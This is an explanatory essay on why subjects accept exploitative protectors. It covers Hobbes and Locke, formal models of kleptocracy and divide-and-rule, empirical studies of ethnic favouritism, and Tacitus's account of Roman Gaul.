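# Why People Accept a Powerful Protector Because They Fear One Another More

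## The basic bargain and the oldest objection to it

People sometimes put up with a ruler who exploits them because they expect worse from one another, or from an outside enemy, once that ruler is gone. Political theorists have argued about this arrangement for centuries. A protector is a king, state or other central authority that offers its subjects defence in return for obedience and payment. The subjects' rivals are whoever they fear, whether a foreign army, another group in the same country or their neighbours. A protector usually takes more than protection costs, and the surplus is its rent. The arrangement is a protection bargain when subjects accept the protector's power and price because they expect life without it to be worse.

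The Hebrew Bible has an early example. In 1 Samuel 8 the people of Israel ask the ageing prophet Samuel for a king, and Samuel warns them what a king would take from them. The king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, their best fields and vineyards, and a tenth of their crops and flocks. In the modern translation in the Posen Library's *Founding the Monarchy*, Samuel ends by telling them "you shall become his slaves", and adds that God will not answer when they complain. The people still insist on a king who will judge them and "go out before us, and fight our battles".

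### The comparison

Put generally, a subject accepts the protector when

$$P \le R + C$$

Here *P* is the harm the subject expects under the protector, including its rent, its abuses and any harm rivals still do. *R* is the harm the subject expects from rivals if the protector is gone. *C* is the loss involved in removing the protector, including the risk of a failed attempt.

Suppose a farming household expects to lose three tenths of its harvest to the king. Without him, it would expect to lose two tenths to raiders, and a revolt would take another two tenths. Revolting would therefore lose it four tenths in total, so it stays quiet. Then a neighbouring village burns, and the household raises its estimate of losses to raiders from two tenths to five. The king is doing no better than before, but the household, which would earlier have been glad to see him vanish, now wants to keep him. He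 could even raise his take to almost seven tenths before revolt became worthwhile. Because households differ in what they own and whom they fear, a rise in *R*, the expected loss to raiders, shows up across a whole country as a rise in support.

When *P* is below *R*, the subject would keep the protector even if *C* were zero. When *P* is above *R* and people obey only because revolt is dangerous, little of the bargain is left, and the ruler relies on their fear of him.

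*R* is also a guess about a world the subject does not live in. People base it on memory, the fate of other countries and what the protector tells them, and the protector gains when the guess is high. (A protector that creates or controls the danger is running a protection racket.) The comparison also includes only one alternative, having no protector at all, and half of the classic dispute is about whether that is the right one.

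### Hobbes's argument

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known defence of the bargain in *Leviathan* (1651), shortly after a civil war in which England executed its king and abolished the monarchy. His argument is a chain of separate claims, and a critic can accept some and reject others.

1. People are roughly equal in their power to hurt. The weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody's own strength makes them safe.
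2. They have reasons to fight. They compete for the same goods, they distrust one another (Hobbes's word is "diffidence"), and they care about reputation.
3. Distrust makes attack a sensible form of defence. Some people enjoy conquest. Someone who wants only a quiet life and merely stands guard will in the end lose to them, so even the peaceable have to gather power and strike early.
4. Promises do not help, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will follow. Covenants "without the sword, are but words".
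5. The way out is an agreement among all of them. Each gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same.
6. The power they create has to be undivided and unlimited.

Hobbes's argument depends mostly on the mutual fear in the third claim. It requires only that people be unable to tell who is wicked, not that they be wicked themselves. By "war" he means a standing readiness to fight, much as bad weather means a run of days rather than one shower. In that condition nobody plants or builds, because they can't count on keeping the result, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

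His evidence is thinner than his logic. Hobbes points out that people lock their doors and travel armed even where there are laws and officers. That does show distrust, though it hardly shows that general war would follow if the officers went home. He mentions American peoples, whom he had never seen, as living without any government beyond the family. Civil war is his better case. He also describes kings as permanently in the posture of gladiators, weapons pointed at one another, with no common power over them. But then he grants that the misery of lawless individuals does not follow, since kings keep up the industry of their subjects. So by his own account there is at least one condition without a common ruler that people can live with. (A Hobbesian can reply that a kingdom, unlike a man, cannot be killed in its sleep, so the rough equality of the first claim does not hold there.)

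The agreement in the fifth claim binds subjects to one another. The sovereign promises nothing, so no subject can leave on the grounds that he broke the agreement. But Hobbes writes that subjects' obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them: "The end of obedience is protection". A prisoner of war, for example, may become the victor's subject if the victor offers him life and liberty.

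Hobbes also distinguishes two ways people become subjects. Some set up a sovereign by agreement "for fear of one another", while conquered people submit because they fear the conqueror. He thinks both groups are equally bound, since an act done from fear is still free, as when a man throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The only exception he makes is for captives in chains, who owe nothing. The distinction matters more for explaining why a ruler has support, because the first kind of subjection rests on *R* and the second on *C*.

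### Foreign enemies and fellow subjects

Hobbes's sovereign guards against two dangers, "the invasion of foreigners, and the injuries of one another". Hobbes doubts that a foreign enemy can unite a people for long. Once they have defeated the enemy, or once some of them come to see it as a friend, they go back to fighting among themselves. The lasting reason for a sovereign is therefore the danger subjects pose to each other.

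John Locke supposes in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who liked one another well enough to form a society had "greater apprehensions of others, than of one another", so early societies picked the bravest man to lead them in war. His example is Jephthah, whom the people of Gilead had cast out. When the Ammonites attacked, the Gileadites went to him in fear and offered to make him their ruler if he would fight. Locke thinks such rulers commanded absolutely in war but had little power at home.

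The request for a king in Samuel's time fits either account. The elders' first complaint is domestic. Samuel had made his sons judges, and they "sought illicit gain and accepted bribes" (*New American Bible*, 2002). Four chapters later, in 1 Samuel 12:12, Samuel instead tells the people that they had been living securely and demanded a king when they saw Nahash, king of the Ammonites, moving against them. In this version, they wanted a king because an enemy was approaching, even though a king would be as burdensome as before.

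Hobbes and Locke draw opposite lessons from the episode. Hobbes concludes that the people gave the king absolute power, since they consented after hearing everything they would have to give up. Locke points out that they wanted a king to lead them in war, and concludes that they were appointing a general. The text supports both readings. It is better evidence of how ancient writers understood the bargain than of what ordinary Israelites thought.

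A foreign enemy gives subjects a common cause, and if their captain fails or robs them, they can at least agree on wanting a better one. When subjects fear one another, agreement itself is dangerous, because each group that might help remove the ruler has to wonder what the other groups will do afterward. This fear of one another raises *C* along with *R*, and it is the subject of later formal models.

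### Locke's lions

Locke accepts that an absolute monarch protects his subjects from each other, with laws and judges to settle their quarrels. He doubts that this shows any love for them, since anyone who owns working animals will stop them from injuring one another. But he says that defenders of absolute rule treat it as sedition to ask what protects the subjects from the monarch. In his view, they must think people foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

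Government is supposed to cure the trouble that comes from people judging their own cases, but Locke observes that "absolute monarchs are but men", and a monarch with nobody above him judges his own case against everyone. His subjects are worse off than people with no government, who may at least defend themselves when wronged. Locke also argues that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 is in a much worse condition than a man exposed to that of 100,000 separate individuals. Nothing guarantees that the commander means better than they do, and his force is 100,000 times greater.

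That last argument depends on attackers acting separately, so that they get in one another's way and a victim has some chance against each. Hobbes would say that they join together, and that anyone who holds good land should expect others to arrive "with forces united" to take it. If he is right, people must choose between one powerful ruler and several powerful groups fighting over the same victims.

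Hobbes anticipated the objection that subjects are miserable under a ruler with unlimited power and unruly passions. He answers that the worst any government does to the people in general is "scarce sensible" compared with a civil war. He says people see every tax through a magnifying glass but have no telescope to see the disasters it prevents. He adds that rulers gain nothing from ruining their subjects, because a king whose people are poor and weak is himself poor and in danger.

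This is the best Hobbesian answer to the objection about lions, and it overlaps with what Locke says about working animals, since both men think the owner will look after the herd. But an owner can keep a herd healthy and still slaughter individual animals. Hobbes admits that a monarch can strip any single subject of everything to enrich a favourite, though he thinks assemblies are no better. The answer also works only while the ruler's wealth and strength come from the subjects, because a ruler with another source of both has much less reason to keep them healthy.

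The other half of Hobbes's reply is that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", and that power has to be greater still. Writing the limits into a contract does not help, because if ruler and subjects disagree over whether he has broken it, no judge can decide between them and the dispute comes down to force. Hobbes blamed the English civil war on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign power.

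Locke thinks a protector's power can be limited, and he sets out the limits. The protector must govern for the public good, by published, standing laws that are the same for rich and poor. It may not tax without the consent of the majority or their representatives, and it may not hand lawmaking to anyone else. He prefers assemblies whose membership changes, with members returning home to live under the laws they have passed. Ultimately, the people may replace a government that betrays their trust.

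I think Locke's design mostly avoids the problem of the bigger lion, because the greater power it creates is unusual.

The people do not rule from day to day. Locke says they will bear great mistakes and many bad laws without mutiny, are "more disposed to suffer than right themselves by resistance", and rise only after a long train of abuses. Because they are scattered and seldom act, they can frighten a ruler without becoming another one. Later history fits Locke's view better than Hobbes's. Britain and the United States have lived under divided governments for more than two centuries, although the United States went through a civil war in that time.

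Hobbes and Locke disagree first about the size of *R*. Locke separates the state of nature, where people merely lack a common judge, from the state of war, where someone uses force without right, and he thinks people can live in the first without always falling into the second. Hobbes thinks the lack of a common power is already war. They also disagree about whether subjects can have a protector with limited power. If they can, an absolute protector should be compared with a limited one, not with having no protector.

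Hobbes's case for an unlimited ruler requires both that life without a ruler be intolerable and that no limited ruler be available. Locke needs to refute only one of these claims. If a limited ruler is available, for example, an unlimited one is a bad choice however terrible anarchy may be. Hobbes can still object that replacing an unlimited ruler with a limited one may take a civil war, which the people alive at the time would suffer. Locke would answer that under a settled tyranny the evils are as great as in anarchy and the remedy "farther off and more difficult", so waiting does harm too.

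### Obeying without approving

Subjects can make this comparison without believing that the protector has a right to rule. Someone who obeys only because resistance looks worse is acquiescing. A protector is legitimate, in the descriptive sense, when its subjects believe it has that right, whether or not their belief is justified.

Hobbes himself made a similar distinction. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last part of *Leviathan*, he warns conquerors not to demand that people approve of their past actions as well as submit to them in future, because he thinks hardly any state began in a way that anyone could defend with a clear conscience. In his view, submission is enough to create a duty to obey, but this leaves open what subjects believe.

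Acquiescence and legitimacy can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases people pay their taxes and the streets are quiet. Locke's remark that people would sooner suffer than resist is a good reason not to read quiet as approval. A subject who merely acquiesces reconsiders obeying whenever the enemy weakens or the protector starts to lose, while one who believes in the ruler's right may stay loyal through a defeat, or with no enemy in sight. Acquiescence can also turn into legitimacy. Locke describes how rule that began as trust in one good man gained authority through time and custom, and passed to successors who had not earned it.

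Hobbes did not expect fear to keep people obedient indefinitely. He thought the civil war had taught the English why sovereign power must be undivided, and that they would remember it "till their miseries are forgotten, and no longer", unless they were better taught. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, he proposed that the universities teach his doctrine, so that preachers and gentlemen would pass it on to everyone else and people would be less resentful of what they paid for their defence.

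## How fear of a rival group lets a ruler exploit his own supporters

Hobbes asked subjects to compare their ruler with having no ruler. In a country split between two hostile groups, a bad ruler's supporters usually have a more specific fear, that an equally bad ruler from the other group will replace him, rob them too, and spend the money on someone else. Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of this kind of politics. The models are useful mainly for distinguishing two situations that look the same from outside, one where subjects keep a ruler because they dread his successor and one where they would gladly be rid of him but can't organise it.

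### The politics of fear

*The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel, 2006) starts from a puzzle about Africa after independence. Many rulers there stole on an enormous scale and ran their economies badly. They were also weak, in that they needed active support from a sizeable part of the population, yet they got that support, often from people they were impoverishing.

His model has two ethnic groups, A and B. One of them holds the state at any time, through a leader from its own ranks who cares only about how much he can keep for himself. Each year goes like this:

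1. The leader announces taxes, and also patronage, meaning jobs, schools or contracts that he can direct to one group.
2. His own group decides whether to support him.
3. If it does, his policy goes ahead, and the group still holds power next year with probability $q_1$.
4. If it does not, he falls at once. Nobody pays tax or receives patronage that year, and the group keeps power with a lower probability, $q_0$.

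Two familiar explanations for a tyrant's survival are missing here. The leader has no means of repression, and the members of his group have no trouble acting together. They can throw him out whenever they like, and the only price is a greater chance that the other group takes over. They keep him when

$$\tau - v(g) \le \delta\,(q_1 - q_0)\,(V_{in} - V_{out})$$

On the left, $\tau$ is the tax each supporter pays, $g$ is what the leader spends on patronage for each of them, and $v(g)$ is what that patronage is worth to them. The left side is a supporter's net loss to his own leader this year. On the right, $\delta$ is the weight people give to next year compared with this one, between 0 and 1. $V_{in}$ is the value, from next year onward, of starting in the group that holds power, and $V_{out}$ is the value of starting outside it. The leader moves first, so he raises taxes until the two sides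 are equal.

The leader taxes the excluded group more than his own supporters. Weak states lack the officials to tax incomes, so they mostly tax activities such as growing coffee. In the model, each group specialises in a different activity, and anyone who switches to the other group's activity loses $\phi$. If the leader taxes his supporters' activity at $\tau$, he can therefore tax the excluded group's activity at up to $\tau + \phi$ before its members switch. He gives the excluded group no patronage, because its support is of no use to him.

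Suppose the groups are the same size, $\delta$ is 0.8, $\phi$ is 2 and patronage is worth 1 to each supporter. A group that backs its leader keeps power with probability 3/4, and one that ousts him keeps it with probability 1/2. Being excluded costs a person 3 a year, 2 in extra tax and 1 in lost patronage. Future years count for less, partly because power may have changed hands by then, so the total cost is 3 + 1.2 + 0.48 and so on, which adds up to 5. The leader can therefore take a net 0.8 × 1/4 × 5 = 1 from each supporter. His supporters pay a tax of 2 and get back patronage worth 1, which leaves them 1 worse off than they would be with no taxes and no patronage, while the excluded pay 4 and get nothing back.

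If the succession becomes more dangerous, so that a group that ousts its leader keeps power with probability 1/4, its members' net loss doubles to 2. If ousting him made no difference to the group's chance of keeping power, the net loss would be zero, however badly the other group would treat them. Ethnic hostility therefore protects a thieving leader only if his group believes that its position depends on him personally. This gives him good reason to keep the succession unsettled. Kenya had such a succession in 1978, when Jomo Kenyatta died and power moved from his group, the Kikuyu, to the Kalenjin, the group of his successor, Daniel arap Moi.

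Each group's fear also lets the other group's leader take more from his own supporters. Suppose group A starts growing coffee trees, which take years to mature, so its loss from switching rises from 2 to 5. A leader from group B could now tax A much harder, so A's members let their own leader take 1.8 from them instead of 1. His taxes on B rise too, because the two tax rates move together, and B's members then have more to fear from A. When B is in power, its leader can now take 1.2 from his own people, although their livelihoods haven't changed. Padró i Miquel calls this the amplification of kleptocracy (rule by theft).

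Patronage in this setting lets the leader raise taxes. If he spends a little more on his supporters, he can raise their taxes by as much as they value the extra spending without making them less willing to keep him. The excluded group's taxes rise by the same amount, but it gets nothing in return. When his supporters are a fraction $s$ of the population, giving each of them another unit of patronage costs him $s$ per head of the whole population and lets him raise everybody's taxes. He therefore keeps spending until the last unit is worth only $s$ to the supporter who gets it, whereas a government that cared about the whole population would stop when the last unit was worth its full cost of one unit. If the leader's group is 30 per cent of the country, the last shilling he spends on each supporter is worth 30 cents to that supporter.

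Supporters cannot restrain their leader by threatening worse punishment, because the worst they can do is remove him, and he has already taken that into account. An agreement between the groups can work, under which A removes any A leader who steals from anyone and B does the same with its own leaders. Padró i Miquel proves that such an agreement can end the stealing entirely if people care enough about the future. But A's members would have to give up a leader who favours them, relying on B's promise, and few people in a divided society would do that.

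Padró i Miquel extends the argument to violence. In Liberia under Samuel Doe, ordinary members of Doe's Krahn group saw little of the money, but the regime had committed atrocities in their name, and they expected revenge against all Krahn if it fell. Padró i Miquel reads the Rwandan genocide of 1994 partly in this way. The regime drew ordinary Hutu into the killing of Tutsi, which made these Hutu terrified of a Tutsi-led government. The model captures only a small part of why people took part in a genocide, but it does explain why a ruler might want his supporters to be hated.

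### Extreme supporters and blurred news

Padró i Miquel takes the division between the groups as given. Alexandre Debs (2007), in *On Dictatorships*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, asks what a ruler would do if he could widen it. In his model citizens disagree along a line about one issue, for instance how harshly to respond to a foreign threat. Each of them dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from the one he wants. The ruler picks a policy and a tax, and he survives if a large enough share of citizens prefer him to a revolt. The highest tax he can charge is

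$$t_r = t_o + a(l_r - l_o)^2 + c$$

$t_o$ is the tax under the regime that would replace the ruler, $l_r$ is the ruler's policy, and $l_o$ is the replacement's. $a$ measures how much people mind a policy they disagree with, and $c$ is what each citizen loses in a revolt. The ruler has to worry about his marginal supporter, the one closest to deserting. He gives this supporter exactly the policy they want, so the squared term is what they would lose if the other side took over.

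Suppose $t_o = 10$, $a = 2$, $c = 2$, and the two policies are 3 apart. The ruler's tax is then 10 + 2 × 9 + 2 = 30, three times what the other side would charge. The marginal supporter knows this but stays, because the 20 he would save in tax after a change of regime would be offset by losses of 18 from the change in policy and 2 from the fighting.

A supporter whose views are only 1 away from the replacement's policy would accept a tax of at most 14. Supporters with more extreme views would accept a higher tax, so the ruler prefers to rely on them. They seem favoured because they get the policy they want, but the ruler taxes them for its full value to them.

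Once the ruler has given his marginal supporter the ideal policy, he can make his own rule more attractive only by cutting taxes, but he can still make the alternative less attractive. If he gets people to care twice as much about the disagreement, so that $a$ rises from 2 to 4, the tax rises from 30 to 10 + 4 × 9 + 2 = 48. He would therefore pay up to 18 per taxpayer to bring this about. The supporter gains nothing from the change, and Debs notes the irony that the supporter rewards the ruler with higher taxes for making the alternative more frightening.

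Making public information less precise has the same effect. When people disagree about how serious the foreign threat is, a trustworthy report moves everyone's beliefs toward its finding, so their views converge. If the report is as precise as the beliefs people already held, it halves the distance between any two people's beliefs. In the first example, the distance falls from 3 to 1.5, and the tax the ruler can charge drops from 30 to 16.5. A ruler therefore has a motive to censor a newspaper even if it never reports his stealing.

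Debs offers this as an explanation for why countries with less press freedom tend to have more corruption. The usual explanation is that a free press exposes thieves. Debs's explanation has the advantage that it would also apply where everyone already knows who the thieves are, as is the case in many kleptocracies. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

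Whether a ruler gains from dividing people depends largely on what would come after him. Debs points out that Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, using a very similar set-up, reached the opposite conclusion, in which the ruler takes a centrist position and tries to reduce differences. In their model, citizens get the same fixed level of welfare after a revolt whatever the ruler does, so he can win them over only by governing better. In Debs's model, the ruler's efforts to divide people also affect what they would suffer under his successor. That seems the better assumption for propaganda and censorship, because the divisions do not end when the government falls.

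In both Debs's and Padró i Miquel's models, the other side can't make a believable promise. If the replacement regime could commit to keeping the marginal supporter's preferred policy, the squared term would vanish and the tax would fall from 30 to 12. Padró i Miquel notes that an opposition leader would like to promise not to plunder the ruling group, but without strong institutions nobody has reason to believe him. The ruler therefore benefits from his opponents' inability to make credible promises as well as from their hostility.

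### A revolt that never starts

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) explain in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* how a kleptocrat with hardly any supporters can stay in power when two groups of producers would both be better off without him and nobody fears his successor.

Removing him takes both groups. One of them proposes a revolt, and before the other can answer, the ruler makes a counteroffer. He taxes the group that proposed it as heavily as he can and gives everything he has to the other. The second group stays loyal if

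$$(1-\beta)\,b + \beta k \ge d$$

where $b$ is its income in the year of the bribe, $k$ is its ordinary yearly income under the ruler, $d$ is its yearly income in the democracy that would replace him, and $\beta$ is the weight it gives to the next period.

Suppose each group would have 40 a year in a democracy but has 10 under the ruler. He collects 20 from each, and the other 10 is lost because people work less when taxes are that high. If group 1 proposes a revolt, the ruler can exempt group 2 from taxes and give it the 20 he takes from group 1. Group 2 then has 60 for one year before it goes back to 10. With $\beta$ at one half, this offer is worth 35 a year, less than the 40 from democracy. Group 2 would join the revolt, so the ruler has to lower taxes in advance to prevent one.

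Now a foreign government gives the ruler 20 a year in aid, which a democracy would not receive. The bribe rises to 80, and the offer is worth 45 a year to group 2, so group 2 would desert. Group 1 expects this and never proposes a revolt. Both groups still live on 10, and because no revolt begins, the ruler never pays the bribe and spends the aid on himself.

Income from oil or minerals can help the ruler in the same way, but only if people care more about the present than the future. Patient citizens would find democracy worth fighting for because it would share out that income every year. Greater inequality between the groups weakens his position (the paper's abstract mistakenly says the opposite), because the richer group has more to gain from democracy and costs more to buy off. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius restrained their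 governments for this reason.

Their main example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 32 years. As the model requires, the country was poor, rich in minerals and received a lot of aid. Mobutu kept his officials insecure by constantly moving them between office, prison and exile. Debs traces the career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond, who became foreign minister in 1972. Nguza was arrested in 1977 and sentenced to death for treason, but he was free in 1978, foreign minister again in 1979 and prime minister in 1980. He then fled the country and denounced the regime, yet by 1986 he was its ambassador in Washington. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic made legislators sign undated letters of resignation when they took office. The 19-member Senate had 32 resignations between 1942 and 1947.

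These cases fit the model's general idea better than its details. Trujillo had no great mineral wealth and little aid, as Acemoglu and colleagues admit. Both men also rewarded and punished people all the time, whereas in the model the threat works so well that the ruler never has to carry it out. The economists expect that adding some uncertainty to the model would produce real punishments. Most of the stories are also about officials, who are much easier to buy off one at a time than a whole class of farmers.

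### Citizens who can't rely on one another

The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), had already treated limits on government as a problem of coordination among citizens. Officials respect rights when doing so is in their interest, as it is when they expect citizens to act together against a violation. Coordination is difficult because a ruler seldom violates everyone's rights at once.

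*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to Weingast's game, in which a leader faces two citizens. If he robs one of them, the victim loses 6, the leader gains 3, and the other 3 is wasted. He can rob both, or he can rob one and give the other 1 of the 3 he gains. The robbery fails only if both citizens resist, and resisting lowers a citizen's payoff whether or not it works.

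If the ruler robs both citizens, each would gain if they resisted together, but neither wants to resist alone. If he robs only one, the other citizen's payoff is 1 higher and he has no selfish reason to resist, so the victim gives up as well. When selfish people play the game once, it always ends in a robbery.

Weingast's solution relies on the game continuing indefinitely. Each citizen resists every robbery, including robberies of the other citizen, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever fails to resist a robbery, their cooperation ends and the leader robs both from then on. With Cason and Mui's numbers, this threat deters the leader from robbing either citizen if citizens value the next round more than a quarter as much as the present one.

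Cason and Mui noticed that a leader can use repetition too, by making the favoured citizen the next victim if he resists on the current victim's behalf. They tested this with students in Australia and the United States, who played for money in groups of three. The leaders discovered the strategy on their own. Among the eight-round games that mostly ended in robbery, there were nine in which the favoured citizen resisted alone in the first round, and in eight of those the leader targeted him next. Leaders practised divide and conquer at least half the time even when the same three people played together repeatedly. When the experimenters shuffled the citizens' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, the favoured citizen resisted significantly more often.

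Resistance became more common when the two citizens could privately signal their intentions before choosing, and the favoured citizen's message mattered most. Cason and Mui (2015) later let citizens write freely to each other, and the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent (*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*). The leaders' habit of punishing whoever sided with the victim would probably carry over to a dictatorship, but the percentages would not, because students playing for a few dollars have no ethnic history and no risk of prison.

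A secret ballot would help show whether a ruler survives because his subjects can't coordinate against him or because they fear his successor. In the first case they would vote him out, since marking a ballot takes no coordination and exposes nobody, while in the second they would vote to keep him. Padró i Miquel mentions that Mathieu Kérékou of Benin won re-election after his country introduced multiparty elections. This suggests that at least some authoritarian rulers have real support, though it doesn't show whether that support comes from fear, patronage or affection.

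The remedies also differ. Private communication, anonymity and a clear public line that the ruler must not cross help people who have failed to act together. They do little for people who could already remove their leader but are afraid of the other group. Those people need some assurance about how the other group would treat them. In the earlier comparison, difficulty in acting together raises *C*, the cost of getting rid of the ruler, and fear of the successor raises *R*.

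In Padró i Miquel's model, the groups could end the ruler's stealing by agreeing to resist him together, but they don't because they distrust each other. A ruler who sets them against each other makes a joint revolt less likely and also makes his own group more anxious about what would follow one.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

A ruler's support base is the smallest part of the population whose backing he needs to stay in power. Its size limits what he can take. In a simple illustration using Debs's equation, citizens are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, the replacement regime's policy is at 5, and the other numbers are the same as before ($t_o = 10$, $a = 2$, $c = 2$). The ruler recruits supporters starting at one end of the line and moving inward.

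| Share of citizens the ruler needs | Marginal supporter's distance from the alternative | Highest tax he can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 44 |
| 20% | 3 | 30 |
| 30% | 2 | 20 |
| 40% | 1 | 14 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 12 |

A ruler who needs the support of half the country has to win over people in the middle, who have little to fear from the other side. He ends up with the same policy as the alternative, and his tax can exceed the alternative's only by the cost of a revolt. Debs shows that dividing people therefore becomes more profitable when repression shrinks the ruler's support base, because the remaining supporters are more extreme. Repression that only makes revolt more costly lets him raise the tax but gives him no extra reason to divide people.

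In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on fear. They distinguish the selectorate (everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader) from the winning coalition (the minimum number whose support he needs). When the winning coalition is small, he can afford to pay its members privately, and public services suffer. As the coalition grows, private payments get too expensive and he does better with policies that benefit everyone.

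In Padró i Miquel's model, a leader with a narrow base wastes more on patronage because more people outside it share the cost. But if his group is a large majority, its members fear being ruled next by a leader with a very narrow base, which is the worst kind. That fear lets their own leader take more from them, and in principle this can outweigh the benefits of his broad base. A broad base therefore restrains a ruler most reliably when his supporters do not fear exploitation by a small rival group.

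Supporters must also be able to hold a ruler to what he owes them. Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, notes that every leader is tempted to deny large debts to those who helped him win. A leader cannot recruit help with promises if nobody can hold him to account, so even a strong one needs a court or council of supporters with some power over him. All of these limits exist because he needs other people to fight and administer for him, and advanced AI might reduce that need.

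### Testing the models on ethnic favouritism

If supporters fear exclusion, it must harm them in some way, and many researchers have tried to measure how much. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2016) tracked several thousand ethnic regions in about 140 countries from 1992 to 2013, using satellite images of lights at night as a rough measure of local economic activity and public spending. A region's lights were 7 to 10 per cent brighter when it was the political leader's ethnic homeland. The pattern was not confined to Africa, poor countries or autocracies.

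The timing of the favouritism also fits the models. VoxEU's *Ethnic favouritism* reports that it increases around elections in which the leader's office is at stake, which points to political calculation and not just fondness for one's own people. The gains are also temporary, so a group has something to lose when its leader goes.

*The value of democracy* (Robin Burgess, Jedwab, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2015) examined road building in Kenya from 1963 to 2011 and found that districts sharing the president's ethnicity received twice the spending on roads. This fits slightly awkwardly with Padró i Miquel's 2006 paper, in which he argues that rulers neglect roads and prefer to pay wages, because a road is still there after a coup and gives supporters no reason to defend the ruler who built it. Both findings could hold, since rulers may have built too few roads overall while putting most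 of them in their own group's districts.

The Kenyan results also limit the original argument. His model doesn't distinguish between democracy and dictatorship, and in 2006 he wrote that African democracies had behaved no differently in supporting kleptocrats. But *The value of democracy* (2013), the working-paper version of the Kenyan study, reports that favouritism in road spending disappears in periods of democracy. De Luca and his co-authors found no such improvement across countries when autocracies became weak democracies. Their result deserves more weight as a general rule, because the Kenyan study covers only one country and one kind of spending. Still, the Kenyan study shows that elections can reduce what a group loses by being out of power, which would weaken its leader's hold over it.

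Other researchers find less favouritism, or find it in unexpected places. A study of six African countries by Daniel Posner and a co-author, covering a range of goods since the 1960s, found that favouritism was real but inconsistent and limited, MIT News reported. *Explaining ethno-regional favouritism in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the largest study of the region so far, combines surveys on public and private goods. It finds that only the few people who live outside their group's own areas benefit from sharing the leader's ethnicity, and that the benefit falls as the group's share of a district rises. *Who Benefits?* (Beiser-McGrath, Müller-Crepon and Pengl, 2020) also finds that who gains depends on the ethnic make-up of the local population.

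This finding doesn't fit well with the idea that a leader pays off his whole group. It makes more sense if he can count on support in the group's heartland without paying for it, perhaps because people there have the most to fear from a change of leader, and spends his money where support is less certain. But the finding does not establish this explanation, because a government that can't deliver services in its own strongholds would produce much the same figures.

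Evidence on farm prices bears more directly on whether rulers exploit their own side. In a 2007 study, Kimuli Kasara found that African leaders extracted more from farmers in their own ethnic home regions than from other farmers. Lennart Kaplan, in a working paper for the Kiel Institute, linked data on leaders' origins to household surveys and found that rising crop prices did not reduce poverty among farmers who shared both the leader's ethnicity and his region of birth. He calls this "reversed favoritism". This pattern supports the claim that a ruler can take from his own people and survive, but it contradicts Padró i Miquel's prediction that the excluded group pays the higher tax. Padró i Miquel had cited Ghana, where every government taxed cocoa heavily except the one whose leader came from the cocoa-growing Ashanti region. According to Debs, Kasara's explanation is that rulers know more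 about how best to tax some groups than others.

Most of these studies measure only what a group receives. Data on lights and road budgets can't show whether supporters end up worse off after taxes, theft and lost growth, or what they expect from the next ruler. Bill Snyder (2007) reported for Stanford's business school that Padró i Miquel himself said mathematical models test whether an idea is logically consistent but do not prove it true, and that few dictatorships keep accurate records of what they steal.

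*Ethnically Biased?*, a laboratory study of 1,300 people in Nairobi, found very little bias toward people's own ethnic group. It used several kinds of games and a test of unconscious attitudes, repeated at times nearer to and further from national elections. The result casts doubt on the obvious competing explanation, that people back their group's leader because they like their own group rather than because they fear another. Nairobi is a mixed city, though, and participants may show less bias in a laboratory than at home. Still, if Kenyans who vote along ethnic lines don't particularly dislike one another as individuals, they probably vote that way because of what they expect the other group's leader to do with the state.

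## Protection bargains in history and how they ended

Data on night lights and road budgets cover a few decades at most, too short a time to see many protection bargains end. Longer histories include more endings, but the evidence is usually worse. Four questions help compare the historical cases: whom the subjects feared, what they gave in return for protection, whether they could leave, and what ended or changed the arrangement.

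### Roman Gaul

In AD 69, while rival generals fought over the Roman throne, a Batavian prince named Julius Civilis led a revolt near the mouth of the Rhine. Officers from two Gallic peoples, the Treviri and the Lingones, joined him and proclaimed an empire of the Gauls. The other peoples of Gaul sent envoys to what is now Reims to decide whether they wanted "liberty or peace", as Tacitus puts it in *The Histories* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2016).

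The envoys applauded the speaker who argued for war, then took the advice of one who pointed out that the legions were nearly upon them. They feared Rome, but according to Tacitus, rivalry among the provinces also put many of them off. They asked who would command and where the capital would be if they won. The Treviri and Lingones had also sided with a Roman governor during an earlier Gallic revolt, which hurt their standing with the rest. The envoys were quarrelling over wealth, treaties and ancestry before they had won anything, and they settled for staying under Roman rule.

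The Roman general Petilius Cerialis then beat the rebels and took Trier, the chief town of the Treviri. Tacitus gives him a speech to the defeated that states the protection bargain openly. Cerialis says the Romans first came to Gaul because the Gauls' ancestors invited them. Those ancestors had exhausted themselves fighting one another, and the Germans they called in to help had enslaved friend and enemy alike. Rome now guards the Rhine so that no other German king can do the same. Peace requires armies, he argues, armies require pay, and pay requires tribute. He compares greedy masters to droughts and floods, which people endure until better years come. The rebel leaders would be no gentler, and they would need just as much tribute to hold off the Germans and Britons. He warns that if anyone drove the Romans out, all peoples would go to war with one another, and the Gauls would suffer most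 because they have gold.

Cerialis admits that the harm under the protector (*P*) can be high, but he claims that the harm without it (*R*) is much higher and that any replacement protector would demand the same.

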